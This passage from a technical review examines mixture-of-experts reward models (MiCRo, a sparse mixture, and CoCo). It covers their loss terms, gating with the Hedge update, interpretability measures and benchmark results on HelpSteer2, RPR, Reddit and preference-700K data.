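Here $\bar p_k(x)$ is the chance that group $k$ chooses the first answer, averaged over pairs of answers to prompt $x$, and $\mathrm{Var}_k$ is the variance across groups. $H$ is the loss of a perfect predictor that knows which group each rater belongs to. Shen and colleagues call the extra loss irreducible.

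With only one pair of answers, a mixture can't reduce this loss either. Suppose half of the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose A 10% of the time, so A wins 50% of comparisons overall. A single model matches this by giving A and B equal scores, for a loss of 0.693. A perfect mixture has the same loss, because without information about the next rater's group it also predicts 50%. Only a predictor that is given the rater's group can reach 0.325.

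A mixture has an advantage when comparisons of several answers don't fit one set of scores. Suppose half of the raters choose at random, and the rest follow a Bradley-Terry model in which A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2 points:

| Comparison | Actual share | Best single Bradley-Terry model | Mixture of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 69.0% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| B over C | 69.0% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
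| A over C | 74.1% | 77.9% | 74.1% |

The single model can't match all three shares, because its gap between A and C has to equal the sum of the other two gaps. This misfit adds 0.0035 to its average loss. Knowing each rater's group would lower the loss by a further 0.120. The mixture therefore removes less than 3% of the difference between the single model and a predictor that knows the groups.

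The same split holds in general. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry training as a search for the Bradley-Terry model closest to the population's actual shares. A mixture can reduce any distance that remains between that model and the shares. The rest of the difference is the information that a rater's group carries about the choice, which no model can use without some clue to the group.

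The theorem's formula has a separate problem. Its proof draws both answers independently from the same policy, so their order is arbitrary. Every group then chooses the first answer half the time on average, which makes all the $\bar p_k$ equal and their variance zero. The bound reduces to $H$, even where the true extra loss is positive.

A good fit also doesn't prove that the groups exist. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that, for any one pair, anonymous choices reveal only the overall share choosing each response. A 50% split could come from two opposed camps or from a population in which everyone is undecided. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the two cases. In the example with 90% and 10%, two random raters disagree half of the time, but a rater asked twice gives different answers only 18% of the time. If everyone were undecided, both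 figures would be 50%.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) therefore sets a goal that can be checked with anonymous data: a set of reward functions in which the share that scores an answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it.

Comparisons among many answers contain more evidence about groups than comparisons between two. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies when such comparisons determine the scores of two groups, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that this question is subtler for mixtures than for a single model. HelpSteer2 has only two answers to each prompt, so MiCRo must find its groups from patterns that recur across prompts.

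### Retraining the gate with the Hedge update

In MiCRo's second stage, Shen and colleagues add a description of the preference to each prompt so the gate has some information about what the user wants. For HelpSteer2's verbosity attribute, the description is a request for an expansive, detailed answer. RPR already includes its own criteria. The researchers retrain the gate, but not the heads, on 50 labelled comparisons per attribute, which comes to 250 for HelpSteer2's five attributes and 450 for the nine they use from RPR.

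These comparisons don't come with correct weights, so Shen and colleagues calculate targets with Hedge, a standard algorithm for weighting several predictors. If head $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gives the observed choice a probability of $p_k$, its new weight is

$$w_k' = \frac{w_k\,p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights change. If two heads have equal weights of 0.5 and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 to the observed choice, then at a temperature of 1, multiplying weights by probabilities gives 0.45 and 0.10. Dividing both by their sum, 0.55, gives new weights of 0.82 and 0.18. Training then moves the gate's output for that prompt and description towards these targets.

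A gate trained this way can respond to descriptions it hasn't seen before. New users have to state a preference, but they don't have to label any answers as they would with HyRe.

The experiments used much lower temperatures, of 0.001 or 0.0001. At 0.001, the update raises each probability to the power of 1,000, so a head that gives the observed choice a probability of 0.51 gets practically all the weight over one that gives it 0.50. The target therefore puts nearly all its weight on the head that gave the observed choice the highest probability. The gate can still learn mixed weights, because that head differs between examples. But this rule favours heads with large score gaps. A head with large gaps that is right on 60% of examples can get more weight than one with small gaps that is right on 90%. In HyRe, Lee and colleagues found that temperatures of 0.1 or below put all the weight on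 one head, and more examples then helped little.

### Results on HelpSteer2 and RPR

The table gives the share of test comparisons that each reward model got right, averaged over the attributes:

| Reward model | Parameters | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRo | 3 billion | 0.783 | 0.822 |
| MiCRo's heads with HyRe's reweighting | 3 billion | 0.788 | 0.897 |
| HyRe | 3 billion | 0.733 | 0.682 |
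| Single score | 3 billion | 0.763 | 0.659 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 0.711 | 0.840 |

On HelpSteer2, MiCRo beat the single score by two points. It did better on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but worse on complexity and verbosity. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the lead shrank to less than a point. ArmoRM came last, but unlike the others, it hadn't been trained on HelpSteer2. The verbosity test also counts the wordier answer as correct, and ArmoRM has a correction against wordiness.

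The 16-point lead on RPR is less impressive because the single-score model was unusually weak. It judged only 33% of the comparisons about scientific rigour and 42% of those about factual accuracy correctly, so on these it usually scored the wrong answer higher. Training on RPR's contradictory comparisons seems to have caused this. Single-score models that had never trained on RPR did much better on the same test, scoring 0.775 after training on HelpSteer2 and 0.800 after training on 700,000 ordinary comparisons. MiCRo scored 0.813 and 0.811 after training on the same two datasets, which are leads of about four points and one point.

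ArmoRM scored higher than MiCRo on RPR without retraining of its gate. The two ordinary reward models that Pitis and colleagues tested also scored higher with the criterion in the prompt, though on a broader set of RPR comparisons. A reward model that can read a criterion evidently needs no mixture to do well on this dataset. Training a single-score model on the same 450 examples with their criteria could show what the mixture adds, but Shen and colleagues don't report such a test.

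The MiCRo paper reports results for a mixture with fixed weights, which would help show how much the gate contributes. This mixture scored 0.760 on HelpSteer2 and 0.784 on RPR. However, elsewhere the paper gives the nine RPR scores behind the 0.784 average as those of a mixture trained on HelpSteer2, so the RPR comparison may not be fair.

The gate also weights the heads poorly. HyRe's reweighting of the same heads scored 0.897 on RPR, though it used 16 labelled test examples for each attribute. On creativity, the best head was right 90% of the time, but MiCRo with its gate was right only 63%, below the single score's 68%. Tripling the gate's training examples to 150 per attribute raised MiCRo's accuracy to 67%.

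### What the unnamed heads learned

Shen and colleagues conclude that the heads separate diverse preferences, because different heads do best on different attributes. When they picked the best head for each attribute, the averages rose to 0.811 on HelpSteer2 and 0.921 on RPR. They picked these heads by their test scores, as Luo and colleagues had done. The scores of individual heads also suggest a simpler picture. Here are three of the ten heads trained on RPR:

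| RPR attribute | Single score | Head 1 | Head 4 | Head 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.47 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Storytelling | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Humour | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.94 |

Head 1 scores imaginative answers higher and head 4 scores exact, concise ones higher, so the two are nearly opposites. Five other heads resemble head 1 and two resemble head 4. Only head 9 does well on both accuracy and humour. The heads seem to have learned one strong contrast rather than nine separate preferences. Of the five heads trained on HelpSteer2, three do better on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and two do better on complexity and verbosity.

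A developer can use a table like this to give a head a rough name, but making the table requires comparisons labelled by attribute, which MiCRo was meant to do without. Some heads may also have learned preferences that nobody wants in a reward model. Shen and colleagues suggest testing every head on safety comparisons and switching off any that gives unusually high scores to the rejected answers.

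## Sparse experts: training the parts to differ

MiCRo's heads mostly learned one strong contrast, and its loss favours even weights on every prompt. In June 2026, researchers at Saarland University and several partners tried the opposite. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Reward Models Learn Interpretable and Specialized Experts*, kept MiCRo's architecture but changed the training, so that the gate relies on few experts for each prompt and the experts judge answers differently. Their revised paper, *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, argues that such experts are easier to understand and also easier to adapt to a new preference. (Yifan Wang, the first author, worked on neither HelpSteer nor ArmoRM.)

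The mixtures in the main comparison differ only in their training objective. They all have the same frozen 3-billion-parameter backbone, one linear head per expert and a small gate that takes only the prompt as input, and they are trained on the same preference comparisons. The conventional mixture has no extra terms in its loss, MiCRo adds its penalty on uneven weights, and the sparse mixture adds three other terms.

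### Three additions to the loss

The first addition encourages the gate to use few experts for each prompt. With $g_k(x)$ as the weight on expert $k$ out of $K$, it is the average entropy of the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\log g_k(x)\Big]$$

The normalized entropy of the weights is 0 if one expert has all the weight and 1 if all the weights are equal. With five experts, a weight of 94% on one and 1.5% on each of the others gives 0.19.

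A gate could satisfy this term by sending every prompt to the same expert. The second addition therefore encourages balanced use overall. It applies to $\bar g_k$, expert $k$'s average weight over a batch of prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar g_k\log \bar g_k$$

Training minimises both terms. Here is how they score three gates with two experts and two prompts:

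| Weights for prompt 1 | Weights for prompt 2 | Sparsity term | Balance term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Only the gate that sends the prompts to different experts gets the lowest total.

The experts could still all judge answers the same way. The third addition discourages this by penalising correlation between their judgements. If $\Delta_k$ is the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one according to expert $k$, the term is the average squared correlation over all pairs of experts:

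$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diverse}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{corr}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)^2$$

Suppose that in four comparisons, one expert scores the chosen answer above the rejected one by 2, 1, −1 and −2. An expert with margins of 4, 2, −2 and −4 has a correlation of 1 with the first, so the pair gets the full penalty. An expert with margins of 1, −2, 2 and −1 has a correlation of 0 with the first, so that pair gets none. The correlation is squared, so exact opposites are also penalised in full. The term therefore discourages pairs like MiCRo's heads 1 and 4, where one favoured imaginative answers and the other exact ones, even though such a pair might be useful.

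The full loss adds these terms to MiCRo's mixture loss, usually with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mixture}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diverse}}$$

The mixture loss blends the experts' probabilities, but the finished model scores an answer with a weighted sum of the experts' scores, as ArmoRM does. The two rules can disagree when several experts share the weight, though they give nearly the same result when one expert has almost all of it.

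None of these terms refers to the meaning of a prompt or an answer, so low values don't guarantee that a person could understand the experts. Wang and colleagues therefore ask whether the prompts that give an expert a high weight share a theme, whether that expert judges answers to those prompts better than the other experts do, and whether a developer can recombine the experts to represent a preference that was absent from training.

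### Sorting Reddit questions without the labels

The first experiment used Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of paired replies to Reddit posts in which the reply with more votes counts as the better one. Wang and colleagues grouped 16 forums into four categories: academic, professional (such as law and medicine), cooking and fiction. They trained five experts on 36,000 pairs with the forum names left out.

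They then labelled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts on which it had the highest weights. An expert's purity is the share of its top 50 test prompts that belong to that category. Its specialisation is its accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all five experts on it.

| | Conventional mixture | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 60.8% | 84.8% |
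| Specialisation (percentage points) | −0.43 | 5.56 |
| Accuracy of the whole model | 72.9% | 70.2% |

Academic prompts make up 41% of the test set, so an expert with a random selection of prompts would have a purity of about 41%. The sparse mixture sorts prompts much better than chance, but it predicts people's choices less accurately than the conventional mixture.

The gate also made a distinction that isn't in the four labels. It gave 97% of the weight to one academic expert on a question about why an atomic shell can hold 18 electrons, and 78% to the other on a question about contact between Eastern and Western philosophy. It gave the professional expert 99% on a prompt from a flat owner whose neighbours had called the police over 300 times.

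Wang and colleagues also tried 27 combinations of strengths for the three terms. Five of these runs show what the terms do:

| Strength of sparsity, balance and diversity | Average entropy of the weights | Purity | Specialisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.991 | 74.4% | −1.00 | 70.7% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.087 | 43.2% | 0.06 | 71.4% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.200 | 85.6% | 5.77 | 69.6% |
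| 1, 0.5, 2 | 0.161 | 92.0% | 1.35 | 70.5% |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.104 | 54.8% | 3.98 | 66.2% |

Without the diversity term, the gate picked one expert for each prompt, but purity was close to chance and the experts were equally good at everything. The highest purity, 92.0%, came from a gate that sent nearly every prompt to the same expert. This can happen because purity depends only on how an expert's prompts rank by weight, so an expert can have 50 cooking prompts at the top of its list even if its weight on each is tiny.

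For the same reason, a mixture with nearly equal weights and no added terms reached 74.4% in this run, so the 60.8% for the conventional mixture could easily have been higher or lower. Specialisation is the better measure, and the setting that Wang and colleagues adopted had the highest of the 27. Five others also used all three terms and kept all the experts in use. Their specialisation scores were between 3.3 and 4.7, so the effect doesn't depend on one lucky setting.

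### What specialisation measures

The accuracy of each expert in the adopted run gives a more mixed picture than the average:

| Test prompts | Academic expert (humanities) | Academic expert (sciences) | Professional expert | Cooking expert | Fiction expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 65.8% | 67.6% | 62.4% | 55.9% | 69.5% |
| Professional | 58.9% | 52.3% | 67.4% | 52.3% | 68.8% |
| Cooking | 61.3% | 61.7% | 49.6% | 68.4% | 59.8% |
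| Fiction | 63.3% | 56.3% | 66.3% | 46.3% | 68.3% |

The cooking expert fits its label. It scores 68.4% on cooking, a specialisation of 8.2 points over the five experts' average of 60.2%. The fiction expert is the best on fiction, but also on academic and professional prompts. Its skill is therefore more general than its label, which describes the prompts where it gets the most weight.

An expert can also score higher on specialisation because the other experts do badly on its topic. The cooking expert does worse than guessing on fiction, which lowers the average against which the fiction expert is compared. A score of 5.77 therefore doesn't mean that the experts beat an undivided reward model by that much on their own topics.

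For academic prompts, the gate gives the two academic experts 61% of the weight on average, although the fiction expert is more accurate on them. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to mismatches like this. But the losses they report for each category don't add up to the overall loss, so it is unclear how much accuracy a better gate would recover.

### Changing the weights by hand

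If an expert's theme reflects its role, giving that expert more weight should change the model's choices in a predictable direction. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained ten experts on RPR with the desired criterion included in each prompt, then omitted it from the test prompts. For each of 17 attributes, such as humour or clarity, they chose the expert whose top 100 validation prompts most often asked for that attribute.

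They then set that expert's weight to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% and scaled the others down. For example, if three experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising the first to 0.75 lowers the others to 0.15 and 0.10. They counted how many pairs the model got wrong without the expert but right with it, and how many changed the other way.

Averaged over the four weights, the sparse mixture corrected 4.2 percentage points more of the wrong pairs than the strongest baseline, and it made few of the right pairs wrong. At full weight, where the chosen expert decides alone, it corrected more than 60% of the wrong pairs. An expert that guessed would correct about half of them, but it would also make about half of the right pairs wrong. The low number of right pairs that the mixture made wrong is therefore better evidence than the correction rate that the expert responds to the attribute.

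Experts picked at random from the sparse mixture also changed many choices, so part of the effect comes from having experts whose outputs differ, whatever their themes.

### Twenty experts on general preference data

For the next experiment, Wang and colleagues drew 36,000 training pairs from preference-700K, a pool of about 700,000 comparisons. According to Shen and colleagues, the pool combines several datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, UltraFeedback and the Reddit data. The pool has no agreed set of categories, so Wang and colleagues trained 20 experts and had a language model describe what the top 20 validation prompts for each expert had in common.

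To test a description, they had a second language model judge whether each of 200 test prompts matched it. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the gate's weights. They measured specialisation on the tenth of test prompts with the highest weights for each expert. These are seven of the 20 experts, with the descriptions shortened:

| Prompts that give the expert a high weight | Fidelity | Specialisation |
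|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.42 | 32.0 |
| Step-by-step tasks with numbers or lists | 0.51 | 26.0 |
| Advice or feedback on a personal, professional or academic problem | 0.43 | 22.1 |
| Software engineering and IT advice | −0.19 | 19.5 |
| Problems with cooking, baking or home maintenance | 0.32 | 15.8 |
| Questions that contain a factual error or an impossibility | 0.30 | 3.9 |
| Requests for illegal, harmful or sexually explicit help | 0.62 | 3.4 |

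The accuracy of an expert's description doesn't always show how skilled the expert is. The software expert's description is wrong, since prompts that match it tend to put less weight on that expert, yet the expert is 19.5 points more accurate than average on the prompts it receives. The expert for illegal and harmful requests has one of the two most accurate descriptions but the lowest specialisation of all 20 experts.

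Several experts are near-duplicates. Three have descriptions about harmful requests, and the weights of two of these correlate at 0.96. The diversity term doesn't prevent this, because it penalises experts for judging answers alike, not for receiving the same prompts.

The table below gives the averages. It includes SARM and WIMHF, two reward models based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts the internal representation of a text into a list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

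| Model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 83.5% | – | – |
| Conventional mixture | 84.8% | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| MiCRo | 84.7% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Sparse mixture | 83.8% | 0.38 | 15.13 |
| SARM | 75.7% | 0.09 | 2.48 |
| WIMHF | 60.4% | 0.21 | −9.06 |

The sparse mixture has modestly higher fidelity than the conventional one, and its experts are much more specialised. Together, though, they predict choices only about as well as a single score does.

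Five human annotators looked at the top ten prompts of five experts from each model. They rated the sparse mixture's prompts as the most coherent, a statistically significant difference. They also rated its descriptions highest, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The results held with a different 8-billion-parameter backbone, where specialisation was 16.75. They were weaker on LMArena, a set of votes from a public chatbot comparison site, with fidelity of 0.23 and specialisation of 7.88. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no specialisation (0.07) with 20 experts on Reddit data.

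When Wang and colleagues raised the number of experts from 10 to 50, fidelity peaked at 30 and specialisation fell steadily. More experts allow finer themes, but each has less data from which to learn a distinct way of judging.

### Adapting to a preference with 50 examples

To test recombination, Wang and colleagues took the models trained on preference-700K, froze the experts and retrained only the gate with the Hedge update. They used 50 labelled pairs for each of seven RPR attributes. HyRe, which has no gate, adjusted the weights of 20 heads instead.

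| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture | 46.3% | 72.1% | 25.8 |
| SARM | 48.8% | 64.1% | 15.3 |
| Conventional mixture | 43.9% | 53.5% | 9.6 |
| MiCRo | 43.9% | 53.3% | 9.4 |
| HyRe | 43.5% | 49.5% | 6.0 |
| ArmoRM | 42.2% | 42.9% | 0.6 |

The models start below 50% because they tend to score the exact answer above the imaginative one, whichever the attribute calls for. Before adaptation, the sparse mixture was right on 79% of the factual accuracy pairs but only 30% of the humour pairs. Adaptation raised these figures to 84% and 81%. User-friendliness improved much less than humour, from 40% to 55%. Adapting on just five examples gave an average gain of about 14 points, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 examples.

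### Why ArmoRM scores 43% here and 84% elsewhere

The MiCRo paper reports an average of 84.0% for ArmoRM on RPR, about twice the figure in the table. The choice of attributes doesn't explain the gap, since ArmoRM also averages 84% in that paper on the seven attributes that Wang and colleagues used. The humour score alone is 95% in the MiCRo paper, compared with 14% in the table.

The likely explanation is that the two tests give the models different prompts. Shen and colleagues put the wanted criterion in front of the prompt, so the model can take it into account. Wang and colleagues don't say whether their adaptation test does the same, but their scores strongly suggest that it leaves the criterion out. A single head on the same backbone, trained on preference-700K, shows the same pattern, averaging 79% on the seven attributes in the MiCRo paper and 45% in Wang and colleagues' test.

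The 72.1% therefore comes from learning an unstated preference from examples. When the prompt states the preference in a sentence, ArmoRM scores higher without any adaptation. The sparse mixture's gain matters most for users who can choose between answers but can't or don't say what they want.

Even then, a developer could turn the examples into a written profile of the user's tastes, which is easier to check than a change in 20 weights. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write such a profile from a simulated user's labelled pairs, then added it to the prompts of a reward model that they had trained to follow stated criteria. The model's accuracy on the user's other choices rose from 53% with no profile to 64% with a profile written from two examples and 76% with one written from 32, compared with 80% with the user's true profile. These figures aren't directly comparable with the sparse mixture's,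 because the labels differ and they had trained their model on RPR.

ArmoRM's tiny gain has at least two possible causes. One is that its gate can't give an attribute a negative weight, so apart from the verbosity correction, it can't favour an answer that every head scores lower. If three heads score the funnier answer lower by 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, that answer loses whatever the weights are. Experts whose scores are uncorrelated are more likely to include one that scores the funnier answer higher. But ArmoRM's accuracy didn't change on five of the seven attributes. Its 19 heads are unlikely to all favour the same answer in so many pairs, so the other possible cause is that the retraining may have failed to change its gate.

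### Whether interpretability pays for itself

Wang and colleagues argue that the sparse mixture gains far more than it loses. It is 1.0 point less accurate than the conventional mixture on preference-700K, but 18.6 points more accurate after adaptation on RPR. Both mixtures have the same kind of gate and the same adaptation method, so the difference must come from what the experts learned.

That doesn't show that the experts' interpretability caused the gain. Their judgements also vary more, and variety can help even when the heads aren't interpretable. Luo and colleagues put 100 heads with random weights on a 2-billion-parameter backbone and combined them using five labelled pairs for each RPR attribute. The combined heads averaged 84.8%, against 71.4% for a single trained head, while heads from principal component analysis reached 90.0%. On an 8-billion-parameter backbone, random heads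 did slightly worse than a single head, so variety alone isn't always enough.

Adapting the versions from the 27-run experiment would help separate the two explanations. For example, one version has the diversity term but neither of the other two terms. Wang and colleagues report no such test.

The sparse mixture's advantage also depends on the training data. After training on LMArena and adapting to RPR, it scored 79.2%, compared with 78.7% for the conventional mixture and 80.0% for HyRe. It still gained the most from adaptation, partly because it started about five points below the conventional mixture. When trained on preference-700K with the 8-billion-parameter backbone, it scored 80.2%, against 65.9% for the conventional mixture.

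In another test, Wang and colleagues simulated five users, each with a different weighting of ten existing reward models. Adaptation raised the sparse mixture's accuracy by 2.5 points to 94.1%, while the conventional mixture and MiCRo each lost almost a point. HyRe finished close behind the sparse mixture at 93.7%.

Wang and colleagues also used the adapted reward model to train two policies, one for creativity and one for scientific rigour, both attributes on which adaptation had helped. They compared each with a policy trained with the unadapted model, using 200 prompts and a language model as the judge. The policies trained with the adapted model won by 53.0% to 45.5% on creativity and 52.0% to 44.5% on rigour, and scored slightly higher on overall quality.

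For creativity, that is 106 wins to 91. If the two policies were equally creative, a gap at least that large would appear about three times in ten. The results are consistent with the reward model's gain carrying over to the policy, but the differences are too small to establish that it does.

### Experts for topics and tasks

Nearly all the descriptions of the 20 experts name a topic or a kind of task, such as mathematics, summaries or legal advice, and none names a quality of answers, such as honesty or brevity. The gate and the language model that writes the descriptions both receive only prompts, so the descriptions can't show what an expert rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that the themes partly reflect the make-up of the training data.

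The same limit affects attempts to explain an adaptation. When the model was adapted to factual accuracy, the expert that gained the most weight was the one for summarising or extracting information from a text, which seems reasonable. For innovativeness, the expert that gained the most was one for questions with a false or absurd premise. Perhaps that expert rewards unusual answers, but we can't check this from its description.

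Knowing an expert's topic can still help, because a developer who finds that the mathematics expert is weak knows what kind of data to collect. But the expert for illegal and harmful requests would have the same description whether it scored refusals higher or lower than answers that comply.

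## Contribution contrast: describing an expert by the decisions it sways

*Beyond Routing Weights*, published in August 2026 by Wang and colleagues, who also developed the sparse mixture, proposes a method called CoCo (Contribution-Contrast). To describe what each expert rewards, CoCo uses pairs of answers instead of prompts alone, choosing the pairs where the expert did most to separate the two scores.

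### Weight, score gap and contribution

For a prompt $x$ with answers $A$ and $B$, expert $k$'s contribution is the gate's weight multiplied by the gap between the expert's two scores:

$$\Delta c_k = g_k(x)\,\big(r_k(x,A)-r_k(x,B)\big)$$

The sign shows which answer the expert favours. The size is small if the expert scores the answers alike, however large its weight, and also if the gate almost ignores the expert, however large its gap. Suppose three of a model's experts all favour answer A:

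| Expert | Gate's weight | Score gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.70** | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.9 | **0.18** |
| 3 | 0.02 | **2.0** | 0.04 |

Expert 1 has the largest weight and expert 3 the largest gap, but expert 2 did the most to put A ahead.

The contributions of all the experts add up to the difference between the answers' total scores, as ArmoRM's attribute contributions do. Removing an expert has a predictable effect because the only step after the experts is the sum, whereas later layers in ArmoRM's backbone could change the effect of swapping a component. If the remaining experts score both answers equally, A leads by 0.29, and without expert 2 it still leads by 0.11. If experts 1 and 3 instead favoured B by 0.11 in total, A would lead by only 0.07, and removing expert 2 would make B the winner.

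To describe an expert, CoCo ranks the validation pairs by the size of that expert's contribution and takes the top ten. GPT-5 then receives each prompt, both answers and a note of which answer the expert favoured, and writes one sentence on what the pairs have in common.

Wang and colleagues also changed the training by applying the sparse mixture's three extra terms to contributions instead of the gate's weights. In the example above, the three contributions make up 24%, 62% and 14% of the total, and the sparsity term would push training towards a more uneven split.

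### What the new descriptions add

Some of the 20 descriptions for preference-700K, the general pool of comparisons, include details that the older ones lacked. One expert favours "detailed, structured explanations rather than refusals or deflections", so a developer would know to test it on harmful requests. Another favours correcting a false premise over accepting it, whereas the older descriptions noted only that a question contained an error. A third favours "broad, tangential exposition rather than direct answers", which few developers would want to reward.

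On Reddit data, the descriptions often combine a topic with a quality, such as citing statutes when answering legal questions. Others apply to any topic, such as a preference for blunt, sardonic humour over polite replies.

The instructions to GPT-5 may have shaped some of these descriptions. They recommend using "rather than" and include sample descriptions, one of which is "follows exact output-format constraints". GPT-5 gave three of the 20 experts on preference-700K the description "exact adherence to output-format constraints". Another sample concerns science-fiction questions answered with detailed in-universe reasoning, and one of the Reddit experts has nearly the same description. Both datasets plausibly contain these patterns, so the descriptions may be accurate, but descriptions written without the samples would be better evidence.

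### How CoCo performed

Wang and colleagues compared CoCo with their earlier sparse mixture and with SARM and WIMHF, two methods based on sparse autoencoders. They used these measures:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Rank correlation between the quantity used to pick examples (for CoCo, the contribution) and a language model's judgements of whether new examples fit the description |
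| Redundancy | Average similarity between the descriptions of different experts (lower is better) |
| Agreement | How often the expert and the whole model prefer the same answer |
| Removal flips | How often removing the expert changes the model's choice |
| Expert accuracy | How often the expert prefers the answer that people chose |
| Expert advantage | Expert accuracy minus the average accuracy of the other experts on the same examples |

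The last four use each expert's own top-ranked examples, from the top 1% to the top 10%. Both mixtures have 20 experts, and their figures are averages over five training runs:

| Data | Method | Accuracy of whole model | Fidelity | Agreement | Removal flips | Expert accuracy | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | CoCo | 68.6% | 0.42 | 92.9% | 7.2% | 85.1% | 3.2 |
| Reddit | Sparse mixture | 70.4% | 0.34 | 61.6% | 2.2% | 52.2% | 0.1 |
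| Reddit | SARM | 62.7% | 0.16 | 68.3% | 1.4% | 56.6% | 0.7 |
| Reddit | WIMHF | 65.5% | 0.23 | 62.6% | 8.9% | 56.0% | 0.5 |
| 700K | CoCo | 83.6% | 0.36 | 97.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 1.7 |
| 700K | Sparse mixture | 84.4% | 0.26 | 87.9% | 0.6% | 78.3% | 17.8 |
| 700K | SARM | 75.7% | 0.06 | 64.4% | 0.7% | 52.3% | 1.0 |
| 700K | WIMHF | 60.4% | 0.20 | 59.7% | 7.2% | 54.3% | −7.6 |

CoCo has the highest fidelity, agreement and expert accuracy on both datasets, but its overall accuracy is one or two points lower than the sparse mixture's. Its fidelity is still modest, so a description gives only a rough idea of where an expert will contribute. Redundancy fell from 0.82 to 0.67 on Reddit but rose from 0.59 to 0.65 on preference-700K.

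Five people also rated five experts or features from each method on the Reddit data, looking at the top ten examples and the description for each one. They rated CoCo highest for both the coherence of the examples and the quality of the descriptions. In Wang and colleagues' earlier study, which used the same procedure, annotators showed only fair to moderate agreement.

### High agreement without distinct experts

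The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because ranking pairs by an expert's contribution raises agreement almost automatically. It selects pairs in which that expert supplies most of the difference between the two answers' scores, and the total then usually favours the same answer as the expert. It also selects pairs with large score gaps, which are probably easier to judge.

Training a version without the three extra terms confirms that a model can score high on both measures without distinct experts. On Reddit data, this version reached 99.8% agreement and 95.2% expert accuracy, both above CoCo's figures. But its experts had learned to judge in almost the same way, with an advantage of 0.1 points, and removing one changed 0.02% of decisions. Wang and colleagues conclude that high agreement alone doesn't make experts interpretable.

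CoCo's results on preference-700K suggest the same thing. Its experts were right on 94.4% of their top examples, an advantage of 1.7 points, so the other experts averaged 92.7% on those examples. Almost any expert would have made the same choice, which explains why removing one changed only 1.3% of decisions. In the sparse mixture, the other experts averaged 60.4% on an expert's top examples, so its experts were much more distinct.

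The change in training may have caused this. The original diversity term penalises experts for judging answers alike, whereas CoCo's version penalises them for making large contributions to the same pairs, regardless of which answer they favour. Two experts with identical judgements can therefore avoid CoCo's penalty if the gate uses them on different prompts.

The number of experts also affects the comparison. On Reddit data, with 5 experts instead of 20, the sparse mixture's removal flips rose to 26.7%, against 6.6% for CoCo, and its expert advantage was 5.1 points, against 1.9 for CoCo. CoCo still had higher agreement and expert accuracy. CoCo's removal flips varied erratically, from 0.1% with 10 experts to 7.9% with 20 and 0.5% with 30, so the 7.2% in the main results isn't a stable property of the method.

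### Better ranking or better training

CoCo changes both the training and the choice of examples. Wang and colleagues also tested the two changes separately on Reddit data:

| Training terms apply to | Examples ranked by | Agreement | Removal flips | Expert accuracy | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate's weights | Gate's weight | 57.6% | 1.3% | 51.2% | −0.4 |
| Gate's weights | Contribution | 64.5% | 0.2% | 59.9% | 4.4 |
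| Contributions | Gate's weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% | 1.2 |
| Contributions | Score gap | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% | 6.6 |
| Contributions | Contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% | 6.2 |

Ranking experts by contribution instead of weight raised agreement by 7 points with the old training and 16 with the new. The new training itself raised agreement by more: 20 points when experts were ranked by weight and 29 when they were ranked by contribution. A developer who applies CoCo's ranking to an existing sparse mixture can therefore expect a smaller improvement than the headline figures.

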